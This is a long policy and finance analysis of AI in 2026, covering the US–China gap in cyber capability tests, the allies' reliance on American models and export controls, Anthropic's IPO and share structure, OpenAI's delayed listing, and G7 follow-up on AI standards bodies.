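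Hacking was still a weakness for the Chinese models in the summer. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports British and American government tests of Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro. Given 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, whereas the best American models did so in 20 cases on average. In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, and the American models reached between 28 and 29. That month Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that open models were four to seven months behind in hacking, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

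In December, UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) repeated that estimate and judged that the gap had broadly held. The institute had tested the newer Kimi on three new simulated networks with stronger defences, where it did about as well as Mythos 5. The June order covered Mythos 5, but less than five months after that model's release, anyone could download a Chinese model that performed about as well in these tests. The American companies had made further progress by then, and the institute noted that Mythos 5 was no longer Anthropic's most capable model.

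China seems to have been about three to seven months behind in publicly available models at the end of 2026, depending on the test. That is about half of CAISI's estimate, but CAISI used different and probably harder tests, and on those the gap may have shrunk less. These comparisons also leave out models that the laboratories have built but not released, which matter a great deal for Rossi's argument because a government may get to use them before the public does.

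### Is a short lead useless?

Rossi's last point, as IANS summarizes it, compares the length of the lead with the time needed to use the technology, but leaves out that the rival also needs time. It reads roughly as saying that an eight-month lead is worthless if an army needs two years to put a new model to use.

Suppose an American company releases a model in month 0 and a Chinese company matches it *L* months later. The allies need *A* months to turn such a model into a working military system, and China needs *B* months. The allies have their system in month *A* and China has its own in month *L* + *B*, so the allies' operational lead is *L* + *B* − *A* months. The numbers below are invented.

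| Lead in models (*L*) | Allies' deployment time (*A*) | China's deployment time (*B*) | Operational lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 24 | 24 | 8 |
| 8 | 24 | 12 | −4 |
| 3 | 24 | 24 | 3 |
| 3 | 24 | 20 | −1 |

In the first row, the allies take three times as long to adopt AI as their lead lasts and still keep all of it. They fall behind only if they take over *L* months longer than China. Slow adoption is therefore a problem only in comparison with China's, but the shorter the lead, the smaller the delay that would erase it. If the allies took four months longer than China, they would stay ahead with an eight-month lead but fall behind with a three-month one.

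Rossi's conclusion could still be right, but it needs evidence that China puts models to military use faster than the West does. The agency's summary says only that Beijing is speeding up its use of AI in logistics, decision support and autonomous systems, and gives no deployment times for either side. The American record is mixed. Fried notes that in July 2025 Anthropic became the first frontier AI company authorised to run its models on classified US government networks, and American forces were using Claude against Iran within a year. But replacing a working system because of a contract dispute that did not involve China adds to *A*.

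For the other allies, *A* includes any time they spend waiting for American permission. If Washington kept a model from Britain or France for six months, those countries would lose six months of any operational lead they could expect. This connects Rossi's worry about access with the worry about China more closely than the summary does. The June controls lasted only 18 days, which hardly matters in a two-year military project, but a permanent licensing system with slow decisions could shorten the lead considerably.

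The formula is crude. An army that has built a system around one model can often replace that model with a newer one fairly quickly, so *A* should be much shorter the second time. The lead also varies by task, as CAISI's results show.

Rossi's fear is most convincing in cyber defence. On 22 June the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (2026), which belong to an intelligence partnership of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, jointly warned that "cyber risk assumptions can become outdated in months, not years". IANS summarised their concern as the growing capability available to adversaries.

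That is a fair account of half the warning. The agencies also said that AI gives defenders powerful tools for finding weaknesses earlier and responding faster. They addressed business leaders and named no country, company or model. Most of their advice would have been sensible ten years ago: install security updates promptly, replace software that its maker no longer supports, limit who can reach important systems and rehearse for a break-in. They admitted that these actions "are not new". The statement is good evidence that defenders need to hurry, but it is not evidence of whether America is two or eight months ahead of China.

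It does suggest why *A* and *B* might differ so much in this field. A hacker can use a capable model almost as soon as it works, but a defender has to find the flaw, write a repair and get every hospital and power company to install it, including those that rarely update their old equipment. If attackers needed one month and defenders six, a four-month lead in models would leave the defenders a month late, and faster repairs would help them more than a better model.

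### Private ownership or American jurisdiction?

In its headline, the Free Press Journal blamed the concentration of AI in private firms. Concentration varies across the industry. *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a 2026 OECD policy brief, counts 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from nine in January 2024. Quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80% over the same period.

The brief also counts the developers that offer the best performance available at some price. Their number rose from two to eight in three years, and a developer typically keeps its place for only a few months. A cheap and fairly weak model can qualify if nothing better costs as little, so the eight developers' models aren't necessarily equally good. The OECD still calls the market highly oligopolistic, but a government that dislikes one company's terms has more alternatives than it did when Anthropic and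 OpenAI had fewer serious rivals.

Chips and data centres are far more concentrated. According to figures the OECD cites for 2023, Nvidia had 90% of the market for graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, and three companies had 74% of the cloud market. All four companies are American. The overwhelming majority of leading models also come from the United States or China, so a country can choose among many companies, but most of them are subject to one of two governments.

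For the allies, American jurisdiction was a bigger danger than private ownership. If the US government had owned Anthropic, British hospitals would still have lost Fable in June, and there would have been no company to object. If Anthropic had been a private company in Paris, Lutnick would have had much less power over it, though still some, because American export rules can reach foreign products made with American technology.

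Washington, by contrast, already has jurisdiction over the companies, so its obstacle is private ownership, as in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The headline therefore describes the American problem better than a Western one. In the passages the agency quotes, Rossi mentions both "private actors" and "national jurisdictions".

Private decisions can hurt the allies too. Anthropic had limited Mythos 5 to a few partners before Lutnick intervened, and the OECD lists selective access to the best models among the risks to competition. But a company usually wants to sell abroad, and its customers can look for a competitor. A European ministry that buys from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google is protected if any one of them withdraws its model, but not if an American order covers all three.

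*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), a paper from Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, presents this as a choice between "dependency and weakness". A country that adopts American or Chinese AI gives the supplier's government the power to restrict the service, withhold the best models or demand unfavourable trade terms, but one that avoids foreign AI falls behind the countries that use it. Building its own AI is hard because computing power is unevenly distributed. According to the paper, the United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the EU 5%. Uppsala University (2026) puts Europe's operational capacity at about a tenth of America's and expects the gap to remain substantial through 2030.

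The Oxford dilemma leaves little room for open models, which offer a partial way out. A government that has downloaded a model's weights and runs them on its own computers can keep using the model whatever Washington or the developer decides. The drawbacks are a delay and perhaps some political embarrassment. By Raschka's count, the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the leading closed models on 3 December. An ally that wanted protection from American export controls could therefore get it by accepting a lag of about six months with an American model, or three with Kimi. It would still need chips, but it could keep using the ones it had if new ones were banned.

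A six-month delay would be tolerable for a tax office but possibly dangerous for a cyber defence agency, so the allies may not need independence in everything. Cambridge University's Bennett School (2026) goes further and calls complete national self-reliance in AI "an illusion". It argues that trying to eliminate every dependence can backfire and turn ordinary trade into a weapon. Mensch made a similar case at the lunch in Évian, where he asked the leaders to keep supply chains interdependent. Interdependence seems a more realistic aim than a complete European or Canadian AI industry, but it works only if the allies have something that Washington would miss. The Netherlands has ASML's chip-making machines, but most of the other countries at the lunch seem to have no clear equivalent.

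## OpenAI, Anthropic and the stock market

Most of the allies had little leverage over Washington, but the American companies depended on others too, because OpenAI and Anthropic planned to spend far more than their sales could pay for. When Altman and Amodei had lunch at Évian, both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time.

### What an IPO requires

A company that wants to hold an initial public offering (IPO) in the United States must register it with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the market regulator. The registration form, the S-1, contains a prospectus describing the company's finances, owners, contracts and risks. SEC staff check whether the company has disclosed enough, but don't judge whether the shares are worth buying. A company can submit drafts confidentially, but it must publish the document at least 15 days before presenting the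 shares to investors. Buyers can sue if the prospectus misleads them. After listing, the company must publish accounts every quarter and report important events promptly.

A listed company's directors owe duties of care and loyalty to the company and its shareholders. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must also balance shareholders' interests with its mission, as Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) explained. That gives them some freedom to sacrifice profit for safety, but the public can't sue them if they don't.

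Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1. OpenAI had done the same a few weeks earlier, according to *Anthropic files for its IPO* (Primack, 2026). Anthropic had just raised $65 billion from private investors at a valuation of $965 billion, passing OpenAI for the first time, and could list as soon as the autumn (Bloomberg Law, *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI's investors had valued it at $852 billion in March (Morin, 2026).

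### Did the summit affect the shares?

Five days before the lunch, Constantin (2026) noted in *AI rivals Altman, Amodei, Hassabis head to G7 summit* that two of the three leading executives were going to France while racing towards "landmark IPOs". They were about to discuss rules that could affect the value of their shares, such as common tests that might spare them another order like Lutnick's. Being seated beside presidents might also reassure investors, especially those in a company that the US government had just told to cut off its foreign customers.

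Anthropic later warned investors in its prospectus that government actions and attitudes towards the company could cost it revenue and damage its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). It also warned that its views on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (2026).

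Lawyers fill the risk factors section of a prospectus with every danger they can think of, because a company that has warned its investors is harder to sue. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company's list also covers "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and Amodei's reputation. But the warning about government was more than boilerplate, because the Commerce Department had taken two of Anthropic's models off the market.

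Each of Anthropic's seven founders owns about 240 million shares, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Each therefore gains or loses about $240 million when the share price moves by one dollar. This is a conflict of interest, but it doesn't prove that Amodei had the share price in mind at Évian. He also wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, which could easily make the shares less valuable.

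It is harder to tell whether the seats helped to sell shares, because neither company had a public share price at the time of the lunch in June. Later events suggest that any effect was small. Altman sat next to Trump, but 12 days later *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) reported that OpenAI might put off its listing because Altman was holding out for a higher valuation. Anthropic sold its shares at a high price in November. But private investors had valued it at nearly a trillion dollars before the summit, and its revenue had grown twelvefold in 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026). Those facts explain the price much better than the summit does.

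Securities law also limits how a company can promote itself before an offering. These limits may be one reason Anthropic declined to comment on the lunch, but OpenAI, which had also filed, released parts of Altman's speech.

Some critics thought that Anthropic was promoting itself by sounding worried. Days after its confidential filing, the company suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development if its peers around the world agreed and somebody could enforce the agreement. Bloomberg Law's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) recalled an old accusation of "doom marketing", that is, advertising products by describing them as dangerously good. Calling for a slowdown seems unlikely to help sell shares whose price depends on rapid growth, but a proposal that needs worldwide agreement would have little effect on the company's business until others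 accepted it.

### What Anthropic's prospectus revealed

Anthropic published its S-1 on 26 October, but reporters had been writing about its contents since late September. PYMNTS reported that revenue was nearly $4.6 billion in 2025 and $11.5 billion in one quarter of 2026. CNBC published leaked figures that put third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion.

The filing also showed a loss of more than $80 billion, which Collins (2026) reported in *Anthropic unveils plans for largest stock market listing in history*. The loss was mostly an accounting effect. The company had issued notes that investors could exchange for shares. As the shares became more valuable, so did the notes, and Anthropic had to record the increase as a loss. Mowshowitz (2026) explains this in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, and finds that the company had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the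 first half of the year. Anthropic had raised $141 billion in total and still had $131 billion of it. It wanted to raise more because it had committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power.

The most unusual part of the filing concerns Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds a single share that lets it elect a majority of the board. The share has no expiry date and no claim on profits. In October four of the trust's five seats were filled: by Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, the former central banker Ben Bernanke, the physicist Christopher Stubbs and Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body, which seems fair, since none of the four built their reputation in AI safety.

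The founders hold another single share through a jointly owned company, and it carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else, including the election of the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. Public shareholders divide the remaining 49.9%, however many shares they buy. If most of the founders can't agree, their share's votes are split in the same proportions as the public vote. The share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have belonged to the joint company for 90 days.

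This is an extreme version of a common arrangement. Lichtenberg cites data showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. In most such companies, the founders' votes depend on how many special shares they keep. Judging by the share counts in Lichtenberg's article, Anthropic's founders together own about a tenth of the company, and each has pledged to give away 80% of their holding. They could end up owning about 2% of the company and still have 50.1% of those votes.

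The trust is a weaker check on the founders than it first appears. According to Mowshowitz, the founders can overrule it if the employees vote with them, and it would run the company only after enough founders had left. Before the filing, loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, could only presume that a large majority of shareholders had some way to dissolve the trust, because the trust agreement was not public.

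The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* had reported in August that the extra votes were meant to protect the founders from outside shareholders. The votes guarantee only that the founders decide, so they could delay a dangerous model when investors wanted it released, or release one when investors would rather wait.

### A record sale in a falling market

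Anthropic was selling shares in a falling market. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, an index of shares on the exchange where Anthropic would list, fell 5.5% and ended about 12% below its October record, The Next Web reported. According to Reuters, investors worried about how companies would finance their spending on AI and how much they would earn from it. They also feared that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow the construction of data centres. An index of chip makers fell by a quarter over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.

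On 18 November, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Center accused Anthropic of warning about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also criticised the company for dropping, in February, its promises to pause development on its own if necessary. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reported that the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

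Anthropic's prospectus partly supports the charge. Mowshowitz reads it as saying that the company's core plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if that plan fails. Anthropic would slow down only if the rest of the industry did too. It is less clear whether this makes the company unsafe. A pause by Anthropic alone might achieve little if its rivals would continue anyway, but every competing company can make the same argument.

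Anthropic went ahead with the sale despite the statement, and that evening it set the price at $83 a share, above the expected range, according to Ortutay's *Anthropic reportedly prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). It raised $81.3 billion. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) called this the largest IPO in history, ahead of the $75 billion that SpaceX had raised in June. Primack gives SpaceX's total as nearly $86 billion, including extra shares for the banks that ran the sale, so Anthropic's IPO is the largest only if those shares are excluded.

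Trading began on 19 November at $111.50. Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* that the price reached $114.99 and closed at just over $97, on a day when the main American indexes hit seven-month lows. The gains were gone by 24 November, when the shares fell as low as $75.61 and closed at $81.91, according to Faridi (2026) in *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*. The shares had risen the day after the Center for AI Safety's statement, and investors had been selling AI stocks for weeks, so it would be rash to attribute the fall to the Center.

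They have since recovered somewhat. EconoTimes (2026) reported that they rose 11% to $91.88 on 4 December, after closing just below the offer price the day before. AI shares in general fell that day.

### OpenAI waits

OpenAI is still private. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff in August that it would list in 2027, or sooner if growth held up (Dina (2026), *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). In September Altman ruled out a 2026 listing, telling Fortune that it would come at an "ill-advised moment" because OpenAI still had work to do on safety and on how the industry and governments could cooperate (Ma (2026), *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*).

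Altman may well have meant this, but OpenAI also had financial reasons to wait. Dina reported in August that OpenAI's losses were widening and that Anthropic had overtaken it on revenue. OpenAI also didn't need the stock market to get the valuation Altman wanted. By late October, according to Primack, it was raising another $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

OpenAI's revenue is hard to determine because the company doesn't yet have to publish accounts. Journalists usually give an annualised figure, typically a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve. In September many reported $70 billion. Axios corrected this in October, after sources explained that the figure counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does, and that OpenAI's usual method gave about $50 billion. The Wall Street Journal found that the figure was still about $50 billion at the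 end of November, although OpenAI says it is growing rapidly.

OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter, nearly three times as much as a year earlier, and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web. It therefore spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue, not counting any costs the adjusted figure excludes.

### Are the companies as big as countries?

For a few hours on 19 November, Anthropic was worth more than $2 trillion. Canada's GDP was about $2.2 trillion in 2024, but GDP measures what a country produces in a year, not what it is worth. The similar figures therefore don't show that Anthropic had become almost as large as a G7 economy, and they don't support the claim that AI companies are now like nation-states.

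But that confuses a value measured at one moment with a yearly flow, like comparing the price of a house with somebody's annual salary.

The simplest textbook formula for valuing a company shows how much this matters. If a company will make a profit of *P* next year, its profits will grow at a rate *g* forever, and investors want a return of *r*, its value is

*V* = *P* / (*r* − *g*).

Suppose *r* is 9% and *g* is 5%. The company is then worth 25 times next year's profit, so one worth $1.3 trillion would need a profit of $52 billion. That is 2.4% of Canada's GDP. We could also convert Canada's GDP into a market value by multiplying it by 25. That gives $55 trillion, and $1.3 trillion is again 2.4% of it. Comparing the company's value directly with GDP gives 59%, which is about 25 times too high.

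The rates are invented, and Canada's GDP isn't profit, because Canadians have to live on it. But any reasonable rates would show the same kind of error, and how much of Anthropic's price depends on profits it hasn't made yet.

Market values also depend on which shares are counted, and they can change quickly. Bhuiyan (2026), in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, gave a value of $1.3 trillion at $97 a share, yet Ortutay had reported $1.5 trillion at only $83. The larger figure appears to be "fully diluted", meaning that it includes shares the company has promised but not yet issued. At the lowest price on 24 November, Anthropic was worth $999.5 billion on the narrower count, according to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Shares Sink Below $83 IPO Price*. The share price had fallen by 34% from its peak in four trading days.

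Revenue is a fairer measure because companies and governments both collect it every year. Canada has the smallest economy in the G7, so comparing the companies with it is generous to them. Its federal government took in about C$460 billion (roughly US$340 billion) in the 2023–24 financial year, according to its annual financial report. Most of that came from taxes, and the provinces collect hundreds of billions more.

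| | US$ billion a year | Share of Canada's federal revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | 4.6 | 1% |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 multiplied by four | 67 | 20% |
| OpenAI, annualised, November 2026 | 50 | 15% |
| Canada's federal government, 2023–24 | 340 | 100% |

The table makes Anthropic's revenue look slightly larger relative to OpenAI's, because Anthropic counts its partners' sales in full. The companies have still grown very fast. If Anthropic's revenue doubled two more times, it would be close to Canada's.

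Anthropic's revenue would still be less secure than Canada's, because its customers can stop paying whenever they find a better model, while Canadians are legally required to pay taxes. Anthropic also has to spend much of what it earns on the computers that serve its customers. These differences affect how safely a company or a government can borrow. Canada ran a deficit of about C$62 billion that year, or 13% of its revenue, and lenders hardly worried. OpenAI's loss in the third quarter was 109% of its revenue, and it could keep losing money at that rate only as long as investors expected much larger sales later.

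### Does a listing restrain the companies?

Going public arguably makes AI companies somewhat more accountable. To sell shares, Anthropic had to disclose how much it earned, how it planned to spend its money and how its founders would keep control. OpenAI has disclosed much less. Anthropic's executives can now get into legal trouble if they mislead investors about a serious incident, and a bad decision can reduce the company's value by billions in an afternoon.

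But disclosure doesn't give the new shareholders much power. The filing says they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". They can sell, which lowers the price, but they can't replace the founders. The SEC can punish a company for hiding a risk, but not for taking one it has honestly disclosed.

Investors may also push in the wrong direction. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* predicts that pressure from the public market will change how Anthropic behaves, and that the company will prioritize the cost of its programming tool over new abilities in the near term. That might slow AI development slightly, but shareholders who want higher profits could just as easily object to spending on safety research or to withholding a finished model.

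The opposite argument is that a listing gives the companies more money for politics while leaving the same people in charge. The security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders supply much of the material for it. In *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important*, an essay published in The Guardian on 9 July, they called the concentration of wealth and power in AI companies "the greatest existential risk facing society today" (Schneier and Sanders, 2026). They thought protests against data centres, though often justified, were distracting people from this risk.

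Schneier and Sanders cite the millions of dollars that political committees linked to Anthropic and OpenAI spent on opposite sides of a Democratic congressional primary in New York. They also cite Saline, a Michigan township of 3,000 people, where officials voted against a data centre backed by OpenAI and Oracle. The developers sued and forced a settlement that let them build it. Schneier and Sanders want states to regulate AI and governments to tax the computing it uses. They also want publicly controlled AI systems and public money for election campaigns.

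The essay doesn't discuss IPOs, and its argument needs some adjustment to apply to them. Anthropic already had $131 billion before it listed, so a lack of cash wasn't limiting its spending on elections. Most of the new money will probably go on computers. The founders' personal wealth matters more, because listed shares are easier to sell than a stake in a private company, once any initial restrictions on insiders have ended. At $83 a share, each founder's stake was worth about $20 billion. Musk spent nearly $300 million helping Trump return to office, which is about 1.5% of that.

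The founders have pledged to give away most of this wealth and might never spend any of it on elections, but that depends uncomfortably on their own restraint. Schneier and Sanders seem right to worry about this, and the share structure adds to the concern because the founders can sell or give away nearly all of their shares without losing control of the company.

They are less convincing about motives. They argue that both companies profit from the idea that their products are dangerously powerful, and that the companies' disagreement over safety rules is "more marketing than principled concern". But companies that only wanted to spread that idea would have little reason to spend millions opposing each other's candidates. Anthropic also lost government business by refusing the Pentagon's terms, which would have been an expensive way to market itself. It may have acted both on principle and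 to protect its brand.

The argument about founder control also applies mainly to Anthropic. A non-profit foundation has appointed OpenAI's directors since the company reorganised in October 2025, and investors won't know what voting rights public shareholders would get until OpenAI publishes a prospectus.

In August, Schneier and Sanders (2026) argued in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that people who distrusted corporate AI had founded both companies, but that the usual market incentives had since taken over. The two writers wanted the government to run the companies for the public if investors lost faith in them. Investors haven't lost faith so far, even after the autumn's losses.

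Altman has proposed a much smaller public stake. According to reports that Morin summarised in July, Altman offered the US government about 5% of OpenAI, worth some $42.6 billion at its March valuation, and suggested that other leading American developers give up similar stakes. A fund modelled on Alaska's, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil money, would hold the shares. The public would get part of the profits, but the government would also gain whenever the shares rose, so it might hesitate to send another letter like Lutnick's.

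## Who set the rules after Évian, July to December 2026

Altman's offer of a public stake needed the government's consent, as did most of what the executives had asked for at Évian. The six months after the lunch are therefore a fair test of the claim that power had moved to the companies. Two specific ideas had come out of the summit, the standards forum and the trusted partners scheme, but by early December neither existed in the form discussed in June.

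### Carney's model for a forum

Semafor and Hemmadi (2026) both reported that Carney had likened the proposed forum to the Financial Stability Board (FSB), but their source was OpenAI, which had proposed the forum and had an interest in citing a former central banker's support. Carney made the comparison publicly himself in September, saying that a global "technology stability" body along the lines of the FSB would make sense, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026).

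The Financial Stability Board (FSB) grew out of a smaller forum that the G7's finance ministers and central bank governors set up in 1999. The G20 leaders gave it its present name and a wider role in 2009. Its members are central banks, finance ministries, market regulators and international bodies such as the International Monetary Fund. Its *Organisational Structure and Governance* lists 73 representatives, 59 of whom come from 25 countries and other jurisdictions. The FSB has a staff of 40 in Basel, Switzerland, most of them on loan from its members.

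The board can't order anyone to do anything. Its charter "is not intended to create any legal rights or obligations" (Financial Stability Board, 2012). Instead, the members agree on standards by consensus, and each promises to apply them at home and to let the others review whether it has done so. The board reports on who has kept these promises, which embarrasses those who haven't. Every year, for example, the board names about 30 banks whose collapse could endanger the world's financial system. The list has no legal effect, but national regulators require the banks on it to hold more capital and can punish a bank that refuses.

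This works badly when a large member delays. The United States is years late with the last part of Basel III, and Britain and the EU have postponed some of their own rules while waiting for it to act.

A more basic difficulty for an FSB for AI is that few countries have AI regulators with powers like those the FSB's members hold over banks in their own countries. Britain's AI Security Institute and America's CAISI can test a model, but neither can license or ban one. The EU is the main exception, since its AI law already requires companies to evaluate their models and inform regulators, as POLITICO noted after the lunch. Most other governments would have to give somebody the power to enforce the standards before it mattered much who wrote them.

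The comparison is also awkward for the executives who liked it. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis had all spoken of cooperation among democracies, but China has three authorities on the FSB. Companies have no seats, though the charter lets the chair invite private-sector representatives to particular sessions after consulting the members. In an FSB for AI, Altman would therefore take part in meetings much less often than he did in Évian.

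By September OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were working on a different approach, an industry standards body. AFP's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) traces the plan to a proposal by Hassabis for a self-regulatory body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers. FINRA is a private organisation whose members are the firms it regulates, and it can fine or expel them. However, American law requires most brokers to join, and the Securities and Exchange Commission has to approve its rules. The three laboratories could set up a similar body without anyone's permission, but unless Congress made membership compulsory, a company that disliked a ruling could leave.

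### The ministerial planned for September

Macron had said at Évian that ministers would meet in September to finish the work. On 22 September Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he had spoken that day with his G7 counterparts about an international "technology stability board", The Canadian Press reported. The board would evaluate models before their release. That would go further than the Financial Stability Board, which leaves national authorities to inspect individual banks.

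Solomon's talks do not seem to have been the promised ministerial meeting. The G7's digital and technology ministers held their formal meeting online on 20 October, about a month late, according to *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news report that draws on the Japanese government's translation of the outcome. The ministers met to follow up the Évian summit, and the United States took part.

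The meeting produced a chair's statement on the security of frontier models. A host issues such a statement in its own name to describe a discussion, so it commits the other governments to less than a joint declaration would. France used the statement to warn of cyberattacks, help with chemical, biological and radiological weapons, and unintended behaviour that could lead to people losing control of a model. The ministers discussed what developers could do about these risks at every stage, including before release. They also saw a need for a coordinated approach to sharing information about risks and incidents.

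The statement mentioned the option of a dedicated high-level group to connect the four G7 groups that already deal with parts of the subject, but it did not create a stability board. One of the four is the cyber expert group, which the leaders had given work in June. The statement referred to existing bodies for standards, such as the OECD and the International Organization for Standardization. It also relied on the Hiroshima AI Process, which Brookings noted the leaders had left out of their texts at Évian. Under that process, developers publish their own accounts of how they follow the G7's code of conduct. The number of organisations doing so rose from 19 in April 2025 to 31 in October 2026, but reporting is still voluntary.

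The participants on AI security were the G7 governments, the EU and the OECD. The five partner countries that had been at the lunch could join only for the other topic, the protection of young people, and the companies were not listed as participants. The ministers wanted to work with developers "voluntarily", roughly as they had since 2023.

Some of the practical work went ahead between pairs of governments. A week before the ministers met, Britain and Canada renewed a partnership between their AI safety institutes. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) promises that they will share information about frontier risks, work together on technical standards, and explore staff exchanges and coordinated tests. This is less ambitious than a global board, but the two institutes already have people who know how to test models.

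G7 members keep many of their promises at least in part, according to the compliance rates that Kirton reports. The United States scored 76% on the AI and quantum commitments of the 2018 and 2025 summits, slightly above the average, and 84% on the wider set of 2025 digital commitments, where the average was 91%. The G7 Research Group gives half marks for partial compliance, so members fully kept a smaller share of their promises than these scores suggest.

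These figures make it likely that the G7 will keep its Évian promises, but those promises were modest. The request that finance ministers "further discuss" AI, for example, does not require them to decide anything. The leaders' growth statement did not include the standards forum, so Kirton's record is little help in judging the forum's chances.

### Who became a trusted partner?

The plan for trusted partners arose from the American order of 12 June. Stargardter reported that the partners would use the restricted models to build stronger cyber defences, but did not say who had proposed the plan. The phrase "trusted partners" was already in Trump's executive order of 2 June, under which such partners would receive new models early. The plan discussed at Évian looks like an attempt to include foreigners among them.

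They regained access another way, when Lutnick eased and then dropped the export controls in late June. Lutnick therefore made the decisions at first, and Anthropic made them afterwards, while officials who had shown they could restrict access watched. No G7 body took part in these decisions.

Macron correctly predicted on 17 June that access would widen in the coming weeks. The allies' complaints may have helped, but Washington publicly cited Anthropic's new filter and the company's promises to cooperate, and the restrictions had also inconvenienced American customers. Nobody seems to have set up the scheme. In mid-July Bitter still called it a "reported" initiative, and the ministers' October statement, as 春夏冬 summarises it, dealt with risks rather than access.

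Such a scheme had become less urgent by December, because a Chinese model that anyone could download did about as well as Mythos 5 in some British tests. But the US government never gave up the power it had used in June, and its allies have no agreed way to keep access if it restricts a newer model.

Washington also led a group of partners called Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure the supply of chips, rare earths and other things that AI needs. Ten partners, including Germany, the Netherlands and the EU, joined at its second summit in late June, bringing the total to 24, according to Brookings. Pax Silica resembles the chip trade without China that Amodei reportedly called for at the lunch, but the government had started it six months before he spoke. Membership also doesn't include a right to use American AI models.

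### Voluntary promises in Washington and Paris

On 29 September Trump and a group of companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name is misleading because the administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI. The law firm Arnold & Porter explained in its November article *What's In A Name?* that an executive order signed the same day directed federal agencies to adopt the term but did not change the legal definition of AI.

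The accord is a set of voluntary commitments, which the White House began adding details to on 3 December. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

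A company that hires its own auditor can choose a lenient one. Financial auditing has the same problem, so a public body usually inspects the auditors and sets the standards they apply. How strict the AI audits are will therefore depend largely on who writes the January standards and whether anyone inspects the auditors.

No court could fine a company merely for breaking a voluntary accord, but the government can put pressure on it in other ways. It had already cut off Anthropic's foreign customers and kept the company out of Pentagon systems. According to Brookings, a presidential memorandum of 5 June also orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. The six companies may have wanted outside audits anyway, but they agreed to them with a government that had recently acted against a company that displeased it, so the accord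 was only partly voluntary.

Macron's own follow-up to the lunch was the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, signed on 9 November. The text is in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). Six governments signed it: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies and four civil society groups also signed. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio represented one of those groups, LawZero. Others could still sign.

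Eight of the 12 companies from the Évian lunch signed the declaration, but Google, Meta, Salesforce and Sarvam did not. Microsoft and Hugging Face also signed, though they had not been at the lunch. Only two G7 governments signed. Germany's Black Forest Labs, Britain's Synthesia, Italy's Domyn, Japan's Sakana AI and America's OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft all signed although their own governments had not. This suggests that these companies follow their governments less closely than Chinese companies do.

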